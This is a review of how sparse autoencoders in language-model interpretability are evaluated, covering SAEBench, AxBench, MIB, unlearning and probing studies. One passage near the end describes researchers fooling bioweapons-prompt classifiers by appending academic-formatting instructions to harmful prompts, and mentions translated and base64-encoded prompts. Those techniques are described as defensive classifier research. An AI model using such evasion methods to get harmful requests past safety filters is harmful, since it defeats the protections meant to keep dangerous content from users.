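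After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%, so this baseline had not removed the knowledge cleanly either. Farrell and colleagues also ran a control in which the chosen latents still triggered the intervention, but the edit pushed the activation in a random direction. This worked much worse on Gemma 2 2B but just as well on the older Gemma 2B, which suggests that the SAE for the older model only detected biology and that any strong push would have spoiled the answer.

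After this negative result, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (March 2025) reported more favourable results, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) continued in the same direction. The unlearning task, along with SHIFT and absorption, soon became part of SAEBench, the first large shared benchmark for SAEs.

### A problem that came from a company

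Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published on 25 October 2024, is a case study of whether turning latents up or down can reduce a model's social biases. Like most of the tests so far, it used a problem that the researchers had chosen themselves.

*Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to a problem from a customer, the start-up Benchify. Benchify was using language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. It wanted tests without regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the models kept using them. Karvonen worked with the company Tilde on a fix that used SAE latents to detect when the model was about to write a regular expression and to steer it away only then.

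This time the SAE outperformed the alternatives. Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers, and had given up on both. The team also found that its SAE latents did better than directions from supervised probes, which it had trained on data put together for the purpose. Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, called it the first known application of SAEs to a problem "found-in-the-wild", if the claim held up. He suggested that the SAE did better because clean examples of the unwanted behaviour were hard to collect, and because it allowed finer edits with fewer side effects. But he thought the data was annoying to produce rather than out of reach, and guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic examples could train probes that beat the SAE.

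Conmy proposed a baseline that needed no access to the model's activations. A script could check the output about every hundred tokens. If it found a regular expression, it would go back, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and let the model continue. Other readers pressed the team to test a similar baseline. Benchify never put the SAE version into production because it was busy with parts of its product unrelated to machine learning.

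## SAEBench, a shared benchmark (December 2024)

By late 2024, researchers had proposed at least half a dozen ways to test an SAE on something other than reconstruction, but few people used more than one of them. Each test had its own code, models and datasets, and researchers could still publish a new SAE design because it had a better curve of error against L0. On 10 December 2024, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a beta version of *SAEBench*, which ran many of these tests from one codebase, along with scores for a large set of SAEs. They argued that researchers should judge SAEs by their performance on downstream tasks, which they called "a robust signal of usefulness".

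Version 1.0 and a preprint followed in March 2025. The final paper, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), appeared that July at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

### Who built it

Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project and gave their affiliation as "independent". MATS's page for the paper lists them and David Chanin of University College London as MATS fellows. Johnny Lin, Curt Tigges and Joseph Bloom were at Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, where Lin built a browser for the results. Samuel Marks, lead author of the SHIFT paper, was at Anthropic. The paper lists no affiliation for Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy or Callum McDougall, but all three co-wrote Google DeepMind reports in 2025.

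Karvonen, Rager, Nanda and Marks chose the evaluations, and Nanda and Marks supervised the work. Several people contributed tests they had helped invent. Chanin worked on the absorption metric, and Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Conmy worked on unlearning. Open Philanthropy funded the work with a grant, and Karvonen also had a computing grant from the cloud company Lambda. Researchers outside the laboratories therefore did most of the work, while senior people at two laboratories helped decide what to measure.

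### The eight metrics

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Minutes per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation | 9 |
| Interpretability | Autointerp | How well a language model can predict, from a description of a latent, which texts activate it | 9 |
| Concept detection | k-sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept | 3 |
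| Concept detection | Absorption | How much of a word's first letter is carried by latents that should not carry it | 26 |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | How much hazardous biology one can remove without harming other subjects | 10 |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a classifier | 6 |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves similar concepts intact | 2 |
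| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether one can change a city's country but not its language | 45 |

On an RTX 3090 graphics card, all eight tests take 110 minutes for an SAE with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, after a one-time setup of about two and a half hours. The team had set a limit of one to two hours per SAE so that people could run the tests while still developing a design.

Most of the metrics adapt existing tests to run automatically. The original absorption test measured how removing a latent affected the model's spelling. That fails in later layers, because by then the model has moved the information to another token. SAEBench instead trains a probe for each letter and measures how much of the probe's direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. This works at any layer and also catches partial absorption, where the main latent still fires, but weakly.

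The unlearning test tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE. It discards any that push accuracy on subjects such as history and geography below 99%, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. Autointerp uses GPT-4o mini to describe 1,000 latents and then to pick out, for each latent, which of 14 shuffled texts activate it.

### Three of the tests, step by step

Sparse probing takes 35 yes-or-no questions from five datasets. They include whether a biography describes a nurse, whether a product review is positive, and which language a text is in. For each question, the procedure is:

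1. Run 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens, through the model and the SAE.
2. Average each latent's activation over all the tokens in a text.
3. Find the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between "yes" texts and "no" texts.
4. Train a logistic regression classifier on those $k$ numbers alone, and report its accuracy on the test texts.

The team tried $k = 1$, 2 and 5, and focused on 1. A high score at $k = 1$ means that the SAE has a single latent for the concept, even though its training didn't specify that concept. The scores fell within a narrow range, so this test did little to distinguish the SAEs.

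SCR is an automated version of SHIFT. The eight pairs of classes include professor and nurse, with gender as the misleading signal.

1. Train a linear probe to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a second probe to detect gender.
3. Score every latent by its contribution to the gender probe.
4. Set the $n$ latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, to zero. Leave the rest of the activation alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.
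5. Test the first probe on a balanced set of men and women in both professions.

The contribution of latent $i$ in step 3 is

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-})$$

where $w$ holds the gender probe's weights and the last bracket is the latent's mean activation on one gender minus its mean on the other. A latent scores highly only if it points along the probe's direction and also fires at different strengths for men and women. The final score compares the accuracy after deletion with the biased probe's original accuracy and with that of a probe trained directly on the right concept:

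$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

On this scale, SHIFT's original improvement from 61.9% to 88.5%, with 93.0% as the ideal, would be $26.6 / 31.1$, or about 0.86.

SHIFT relied on a person to judge which latents were irrelevant. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the November paper that introduced SCR and TPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made that judgement instead. Scores with and without its judgement correlated at 0.81, so SAEBench left the judge out and chose latents with the gender probe alone. This made the test fast and cheap, but it removed the condition that had made SHIFT interesting, that nobody had labels separating gender from profession. Someone with gender labels can use an established concept-erasure method. The November paper acknowledged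 this, saying its goal was "not to improve on the state of the art" in concept erasure but to measure progress in SAEs.

TPP extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias:

1. Take several similar classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers.
2. Train one linear probe for each class.
3. For each class $i$, find the $n$ latents that contribute most to its probe, using the same formula as before.
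4. Set those latents to zero and measure the accuracy of every probe again.

If $A_j$ is the accuracy of probe $j$ before the deletion and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the deletion of class $i$'s latents, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

(The paper prints both differences in reverse order, which would give good SAEs negative scores.) Suppose deleting the dentist latents cuts the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 65% and that of the other four probes from 95% to 93%. If the other classes behave the same way, the score is $0.30 - 0.02 = 0.28$. If an SAE used the same latents for dentists and accountants, deleting them would lower both probes' accuracy, and the score would be close to zero.

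For SCR and TPP, the team tried values of $n$ from 5 to 500 and mainly reported results for $n = 20$, because a person could still inspect 20 latents by hand.

### Better reconstruction without better results

To compare designs fairly, the team trained more than 200 SAEs of its own, all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. These covered seven architectures, including ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU and TopK, each at three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity. The team trained them on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M. It also scored the Gemma Scope SAEs, some of which have a million latents.

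The main finding was that gains on the proxy metrics did not reliably carry over to the other tests. Most recent designs had improved reconstruction, but Karvonen and colleagues found it hard to tell them apart on the other metrics. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and autointerp scores, but for most designs they worsened absorption and SCR. The larger SAEs probably separated concepts less cleanly. Deleting 20 latents also removes a smaller share of a larger SAE, which could lower its SCR score, but the decline persisted when the team deleted more latents.

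The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put five dictionaries inside one another. The smallest consists of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and the largest of all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss is the sum of their errors:

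$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of five sizes. The earlier example of the word "short" shows why this loss discourages absorption. The word's activation was the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for the letter but not the one for the word. If the "short" latent absorbs the letter's direction, nothing in the smallest dictionary fires, and that dictionary's squared error is 2. If the letter's latent fires as well, the error is 1. An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the full reconstruction, which is perfect in both cases, so it doesn't penalize the letter's latent for failing to fire.

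Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token. Both SAEs in the table have 65,536 latents, with an average of 40 active per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

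Choosing by reconstruction would favor BatchTopK, which scored two percentage points higher than the Matryoshka SAE but had about ten times as much absorption. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. In SAEBench's own comparison, Matryoshka SAEs were best or nearly best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, though they ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction when few latents were active. They were the only design whose scores generally held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

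This shows convincingly that the old curve could mislead, but it is weaker evidence about "practical performance", the term Karvonen and colleagues used in their abstract. Of the five metrics, the team described absorption and sparse probing as diagnostic, while SCR, TPP and RAVEL measure how neatly an SAE separates concepts. The five did not include unlearning, the test closest to a real safety problem. The SCR advantage also did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly.

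Bussmann and colleagues first posted their results on 19 December 2024, nine days after the beta. Karvonen and Nanda were co-authors of both projects. Bussmann's team saw the results as good news for SAEs because a simple change in training had greatly reduced a problem that had looked fundamental. A year later, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pointed out that the nested design still does not guarantee that separate training runs produce the same latents.

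One of the beta's findings turned out to be wrong. In December the team reported that TopK and JumpReLU, which the field had adopted for their better curves, had much worse absorption than the old ReLU design. By March they had improved their ReLU training, and ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They concluded that the earlier ReLU SAEs had looked good because so many of their latents were dead. A benchmark's comparison of designs therefore depends on how well each one was trained.

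### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight metrics into one score. Someone who wants to interpret latents has different needs from someone who wants an accurate reconstruction. The metrics also use different scales, and some are noisier than others, so any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide trade-offs.

SAEBench found that the best level of sparsity depended on the metric. SAEs with few active latents did better on autointerp, while those with many did better on reconstruction, absorption and RAVEL. The best level differed even between SCR and TPP, which work in nearly the same way. The best SCR scores usually came from SAEs with between 20 and 200 active latents per token, while TPP scores tended to be best with more than 400. The team suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also advised anyone with a new design to test it at several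 levels of sparsity, because the effect of a change in sparsity alone can be mistaken for an improvement in the design.

The drawback of eight scores is that almost any design can come first on at least one. ReLU, for example, was the worst on several metrics but came first on single-latent sparse probing when more than 200 latents were active.

### Which other methods it included

SAEBench made it routine to test new SAEs on tasks, but it did much less to get people to compare SAEs with other methods. Its charts include principal component analysis, which uses the 2,304 components of Gemma 2 2B's activations in place of latents. For sparse probing, the team also tried classifiers on $k$ single entries of the raw activation, which reached 65% accuracy, well below every SAE. For autointerp, the team showed that Gemma Scope latents were easier to describe than neurons, principal components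 or raw entries. As in 2023, these comparisons test whether latents are better than other units.

SAEBench includes stronger methods mostly as upper reference points. On RAVEL, this is a version of distributed alignment search, which scored 0.87. In SCR, the classifier trained on the right concept defines a score of 1. An ordinary linear probe on the whole activation appears in an appendix about SAEs trained on a model with random weights, where it reached 94% on the trained version of that model, Pythia-1B. The main sparse probing charts don't include such a probe, so an SAE could rank first there and still be a worse detector than a linear probe without the rankings showing it. The unlearning test also doesn't include RMU or any other fine-tuning method.

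Comparing SAEs with one another was reasonable for what the team wanted to know, because a researcher choosing between Matryoshka and TopK SAEs does not need a linear probe. The "directly comparable baselines" recommended in the paper are other SAEs. The beta post mentioned rival methods only in a footnote, where the team wrote that the best interpretability technique depends on the use.

The first preprint, from March 2025, included the comparisons above but did not state that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. The team added this to the ICML version and explained that it had kept those tasks to cover a wide range of criteria. At the same conference, Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, called for testing interpretability methods on downstream tasks against strong baselines, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, wrote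 that no benchmark yet compared SAEs directly with prompting, fine-tuning and other ways of steering a model.

SAEBench nevertheless became the usual way to evaluate a new SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) called it the de facto standard but advised against using its SCR and TPP metrics. The audit favoured a probing metric with 113 datasets, which was added to SAEBench after its release.

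The *SAEBench* announcement (2024) on LessWrong drew six comments, one of them apparently spam. The other five were about automation, and none asked for other methods either. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea wondered whether AI systems could use the metrics as proxies to search for better SAE designs on their own. Karvonen thought SAEs might be a good early target for this, because an AI system could test an idea by training an SAE and get a numerical result. He estimated that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B would cost about $1 in computing. By the paper's timings, running all eight tests on those six SAEs would take about 13 and a half hours on one RTX 3090.

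## AxBench and MIB, academic comparisons with other methods (January to April 2025)

The SAEBench team had compared SAEs mainly with one another. In late January 2025, seven weeks after the SAEBench beta, a group of academics published AxBench, which compared SAEs directly with prompting, fine-tuning and linear probes. The result was in the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

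Atticus Geiger belonged to the Pr(Ai)²R Group, and the other seven authors were at Stanford. Potts and Geiger had both complained in 2024 that enthusiasm for SAEs exceeded the evidence. The two lead authors, Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora, were Potts's students. The team also had a stake in the outcome, because its members had developed some of the rival methods and the paper introduced another, ReFT-r1.

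### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues tested every method on concept detection, which means determining whether a text contains a given concept, and on steering, which means making the model include the concept in its answers. Both count as downstream tasks, though rather artificial ones.

The main comparison used layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each of these four sites had its own list of 500 concepts, and the team named the collection of lists Concept500. The concepts were autointerp descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, taken from Neuronpedia.

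A language model also wrote the data, in three kinds:

1. Positive examples are responses to ordinary instructions that work the concept in.
2. Negative examples are responses to similar instructions without the concept.
3. Hard negatives contain words that go with the concept but use them in another sense. For the concept "rivers", a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

The simplest of the supervised methods is difference-in-means. If $P$ is the set of token activations from positive texts and $N$ the set from negative texts, the direction for the concept is

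$$w = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

Suppose activations have only two entries, and average $(4, 1)$ on positive texts and $(1, 2)$ on negative ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives $w = (3, -1)$. A token's score is $x \cdot w$, so a token at $(4, 0)$ scores 12 and one at $(1, 2)$ scores 1. A text gets the score of its highest-scoring token. To steer, one adds a multiple of $w$ to the activation, $x' = x + \alpha w$. Anthropic's researchers had tried the same subtraction in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but Wu and colleagues averaged many more examples.

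ReFT-r1 also learns one direction per concept, but trains it directly on steering. Training adjusts the direction until adding it makes the model more likely to produce the positive examples. The same direction then serves as a detector.

For detection, the team reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

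Scoring a steered response is harder, because too weak a push leaves the concept out and too strong a push produces gibberish. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each response 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it follows the instruction ($i$), and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

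A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A model that answers every question with "bridge bridge bridge" therefore scores 0, even though it includes the concept. The team used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to measure the result.

### Results

The table averages detection over all four sites and steering over the two sites in each model.

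| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE, latent chosen using examples | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
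| Word counts | 0.91 | – | – |

For steering, the prompting method has a language model write an instruction for Gemma to include the concept. For detection, a language model judges whether the concept is present. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations without changing the weights.

Prompting was the best steering method overall, but its lead came entirely from the 9B model. On the 2B model, LoReFT did as well. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so prompting probably improved on the 9B model for a reason unrelated to interpretability.

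The absolute scores are low. A response scores 0 if any of its ratings is zero and at least 1 otherwise, so an average of 0.17 means that at most 17% of the SAE-steered responses had no zero ratings, and the share could be half that. With prompting on the 9B model, at least 54% of responses had no zero ratings.

Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and the worst for steering. This can happen if one neuron carries the concept plus some noise and a second carries only the same noise. The best detector then subtracts the second neuron from the first, but adding that direction to an activation also lowers the second neuron, which has nothing to do with the concept. Difference-in-means avoids this because it follows the direction in which activations shift when the concept appears. Jørgensen and Hansen use the same principle to argue that an SAE's representation of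 a concept is in its decoder, not its encoder.

The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers picked the latent. In one, they used the latent whose Neuronpedia description had supplied the concept. In the other, they used the latent that best detected the concept in the training examples, which raised detection from 0.70 to 0.92 but did not improve steering. The SAEs therefore usually had a decent detector for the concept, but often not under the expected label.

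The word-count classifier, which doesn't use the model's internals, reached 0.91. The hard negatives evidently did not make detection very hard, and differences of a point or two among the top methods don't mean much. The steering gaps are far larger and are the main evidence for the paper's conclusion.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics question the use of Neuronpedia's labels. If a label is wrong, the SAE loses points for a mistake made by the language model that wrote it. But the labels also gave SAEs an advantage, because the SAE supposedly had a latent for every concept on the list. Someone who brings their own concept can't be sure the SAE has a latent for it.

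The labels also cause a problem for steering, because they describe the texts that make a latent fire, not what the model writes when someone forces the latent on. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished between the two in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". When they turned it up far enough to have an effect, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent rarely fired on hair-related words but made the model write fluently about hair.

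Arad and colleagues' remedy needs no labelled examples. They force each latent on after the neutral words "In my experience," and check whether the model becomes more likely to produce the words that the latent's direction points to. They discard latents that fail. On the 9B model, the remaining latents scored 0.55 at layer 20 and 0.47 at layer 31, compared with the 0.19 and 0.14 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. Arad and colleagues described the gain as two- to threefold.

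Filtering accounts for only part of that gain. Their own setup scored 0.29 and 0.39 before filtering, so at layer 31 most of the improvement came from other differences in procedure. The filtered scores also leave out the concepts whose latents failed the test, while the rival methods were scored on all 500.

*From Input to Output*, which still used Concept500 in September 2026, addresses this by measuring how the score changes as a filter discards more concepts. Its filter, which considers both what activates a latent and what the latent does, beat the unfiltered SAE by 23% and the filter of Arad and colleagues by 31%. If both percentages refer to the same measure, Arad and colleagues' filter did slightly worse than no filter on the 2B model. Jørgensen and Hansen came closer to LoRA's score in 2026 by relabelling latents with human-tagged data, but they also scored below prompting.

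The other common objection is that AxBench compares an unsupervised method with supervised ones. Difference-in-means, probes and ReFT-r1 all learn from examples of the concept being tested, while an SAE learns its dictionary without any information about which concepts will be tested. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, developed this objection into a general defence of SAEs. They argued that in AxBench the concept is an input, which the researcher specifies and the method must act on. SAEs, they said, are more useful when the concept is the output, such as when someone wants to find out what makes one news headline get more clicks than another. They accepted the negative results but argued that these apply only to known concepts.

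Prompting needs no labelled examples either, so the lack of supervision does not excuse sparse autoencoders for losing to it. Jørgensen and Hansen suggested that the comparison can seem unfair because developers trained the model to follow instructions, but they granted that this matters little for most practical uses. The case for steering would be stronger where prompting fails, for instance if a model were hiding something, but AxBench did not test such situations.

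Wu and colleagues also addressed the old complaint that probes need a new dataset for every concept. They used a language model to write the datasets, and released dictionaries of difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 directions on the same scale as an SAE. Potts later wrote in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his rap song about the dispute, that by many measures it is cheaper to train thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models than one large SAE.

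That is a strong reply to the argument about cost, but it does not fully answer Peng and colleagues. The concept lists came from SAE latents, so the supervised dictionaries still depended on an SAE to identify which concepts to look for. A language model could generate the list instead, but it might leave out the surprising concepts.

### MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, was a second comparison, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Its 23 authors came mostly from universities, including Boston University, the Technion and Northeastern, and none listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Nanda and Potts gave early feedback. However, some of the funding came from an OpenAI grant programme and a Google academic gift, as well as from Open Philanthropy.

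One half of MIB is about circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. The half that bears on SAEs asks whether a method can find where a model stores one intermediate step of its reasoning. An example is the "carry" in addition. To compute 17 + 25, a person adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1. If a language model does the same, some part of its activation should record the carry, and changing only that part should change the answer in a predictable way:

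1. Run the model on 17 + 25, where there is a carry, and on 30 + 47, where there is none.
2. In the first run, replace the units that supposedly hold the carry with their values from the second run.
3. Compare the model's answer with that of a simple program whose carry someone has changed in the same way. The program answers 32 instead of 42.

If $D$ is the set of such pairs, with $b$ the input whose answer is read and $c$ the one that supplies the replacement value, the score is the share of pairs on which the model and the program agree:

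$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{model}_{c}(b) = \text{program}_{c}(b)\,\big]$$

Here the subscript marks a run with the replacement from $c$. This is not a downstream task like those in AxBench, since nobody needs a model's carry for its own sake. But Mueller and colleagues insisted on comparing methods, including simple ones.

MIB also gave SAEs a fairer chance in one respect, by using training examples rather than labels for the latents to learn which latents to replace for each variable. It used the same procedure to select among neurons (the raw entries of the activation) and among principal components, so the SAE and neuron rows differed only in the units available for selection. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the supervised method that had done best on RAVEL, could instead construct new directions for each variable.

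The table gives Gemma 2 2B's accuracy in percent, averaged over layers. The science questions come from a set of school exams, and the colour questions contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). In both, the variable is the position of the correct option in the list.

| Units replaced | Science questions, position | Colour questions, position | City's continent | City's country |
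|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76 | 77 | 75 | 57 |
| Neurons | 63 | 63 | 66 | 53 |
| Principal components | 64 | 52 | 63 | 47 |
| SAE latents | 54 | 51 | 64 | 49 |
| Whole activation | 43 | 44 | 48 | 49 |

Mueller and colleagues made 16 such comparisons between SAE latents and neurons, across two models. Neurons had higher average accuracy in all 16, by 1 to 14 points. The small margins mean little individually, but SAEs are supposed to supply better units than neurons, and they did not do so in any of these comparisons. The SAEs came from two public collections, Gemma Scope for Gemma and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B, so the result does not depend on a single laboratory's SAEs.

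DAS also beat neurons, which suggests that the SAEs missed useful directions that do not line up with single neurons. The superposition hypothesis predicts that such directions exist. DAS had the advantage of supervision, and Mueller and colleagues treated it as a ceiling for unsupervised methods rather than a fair competitor.

No method did well on the carry. Results for Gemma were at chance, and even DAS averaged only 54% on Llama. The models may not add by carrying, or they may store the carry in a form that no set of linear directions can capture. The team left this as an open challenge, and later entrants can submit methods to a public leaderboard that tests them on hidden data.

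Some took it up that autumn in a competition at BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods brought substantial improvements. Potts warns in his notes that a sufficiently powerful non-linear method can find almost any structure in a network, whether or not the network uses it. He thinks the best protection for supervised methods is to test whether their solutions work on new cases, but he doubts that this is enough for the most powerful ones.

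### Does a young field need benchmarks?

Mueller and colleagues described a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, had long been wary of making such claims too early. In *Zoom In*, a 2020 article, he and his colleagues at OpenAI noted that interpretability had no agreed way to judge its work. They wrote that researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, while those who studied how people use computers tended to want user studies. They proposed a third approach, modeled on the natural sciences, in which researchers would make falsifiable claims about a particular network, such as what will happen when someone edits certain weights.

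Olah and Jermyn made the fuller case in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* in March 2024, ten months before AxBench. They compared interpretability to biology when people first saw cells through a microscope. Counting white blood cells is useful, they argued, but it was only possible after someone had discovered cells. They also argued that a single number can hide most of what matters, as in Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same means, spreads and correlation but look completely different when plotted.

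They were especially critical of papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks a property of interest, and then measure it carefully. Careful measurement doesn't help if the metric does not track the property. They counted their own team's work with the tanh penalty as an example.

Olah and Jermyn proposed relying on what they called the signal of structure instead of benchmarks. They argued that some observations are too intricate for chance or the instrument to have produced. For example, Robert Hooke's drawings of cells showed something real even if he had picked the best of hundreds of slides. Olah and Jermyn acknowledged that researchers can easily fool themselves this way, and they did not oppose quantitative work. They wanted researchers to treat qualitative results as full results and to be suspicious of new metrics.

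Potts replied in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*. He was sympathetic but wary. He had started out in linguistics, which in his view still works without fixed standards, and he gave the example of Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, which is still called a program rather than a theory after more than 30 years of intense study.

Potts's main objection was that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. With benchmarks, an unknown researcher with an odd idea can get attention by doing well on one. Potts admitted to some "sour grapes", since Anthropic's ideas get noticed automatically and his own group usually needs a benchmark result. He also complained that most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until insiders voiced doubts, which suggests that even a benchmark result may not be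 enough.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. A signal of structure can show that a latent is real, but not that an SAE does a job better than the alternatives. But the steering scores in AxBench are summary statistics of the kind that worried Olah and Jermyn. The average of 0.17 combines latents that steer well with latents that cannot steer at all. Arad and colleagues found this difference by looking at individual latents and the text they made the model write.

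Potts also feared that benchmarks lead people to refine old ideas instead of trying new ones. He thought the solution was to build more benchmarks and treat each as disposable. His team had made AxBench in a few months on what he called a shoestring budget, and he thought Anthropic could produce a new variant every week without noticing the expense.

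## A probing study that reversed its own result (November 2024 to February 2025)

Unlike the Stanford researchers who built AxBench, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels of MIT had no rival method to promote, and they hoped that SAEs would do well. They joined Neel Nanda's group in the MATS programme and spent a two-week research sprint training probes on SAE latents instead of raw activations. In November 2024 they reported that this often helped, but in February 2025, after a longer study, they reported that it did not.

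Nanda had proposed the project. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had led the work on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs at Google DeepMind, advised Kantamneni and Engels and co-wrote the paper, as did Max Tegmark of MIT. MATS lists the paper as the work of one of its fellows, so this negative result came from a training programme, with a good deal of help from people who had built SAEs at a laboratory.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

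Anthropic had tried a similar idea a few weeks earlier. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on either SAE latents or raw activations to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included synthetic prompts and a "human" set. The team used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained its SAEs on extra biology text so that they would learn better latents for the subject.

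A classifier needs a single list of numbers for the whole prompt. This can come from the last token alone or from max-pooling, which takes the highest value each latent reaches anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, the latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. On the human set, Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better than its latents.

The latents most clearly outperformed raw activations on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. On those prompts, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

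The latents also helped the team find a flaw in its training data. One latent that pushed the classifier strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. Harmless prompts in the synthetic data happened to contain more of these instructions. The team wrote three endings that made the latent fire and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers rated almost all 900 resulting prompts as harmless, so the raw-activation classifier had learned the same bad shortcut. But when the team looked for an attack by inspecting raw activations, it found endings like "Thanks so much for your help!", which didn't fool either classifier very often.

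Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat all this as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline. They also noted that max-pooling loses information and suggested, without trying it, that learning how much attention to pay to each token might improve both kinds of classifier.

### The favourable version

Kantamneni and Engels thought one dataset was too few, so they collected about 60. Each covered a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it was spam, whether ChatGPT had written it, or whether a sentence was grammatical. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and used a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents.

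The researchers knew that SAE probes started at a disadvantage. An SAE loses some of the information in an activation, while a linear probe on the whole activation can use any direction. With plenty of clean data, the linear probe should do better. But when data is scarce or bad, that freedom lets a probe fit chance patterns in the training set. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents might make fewer such mistakes.

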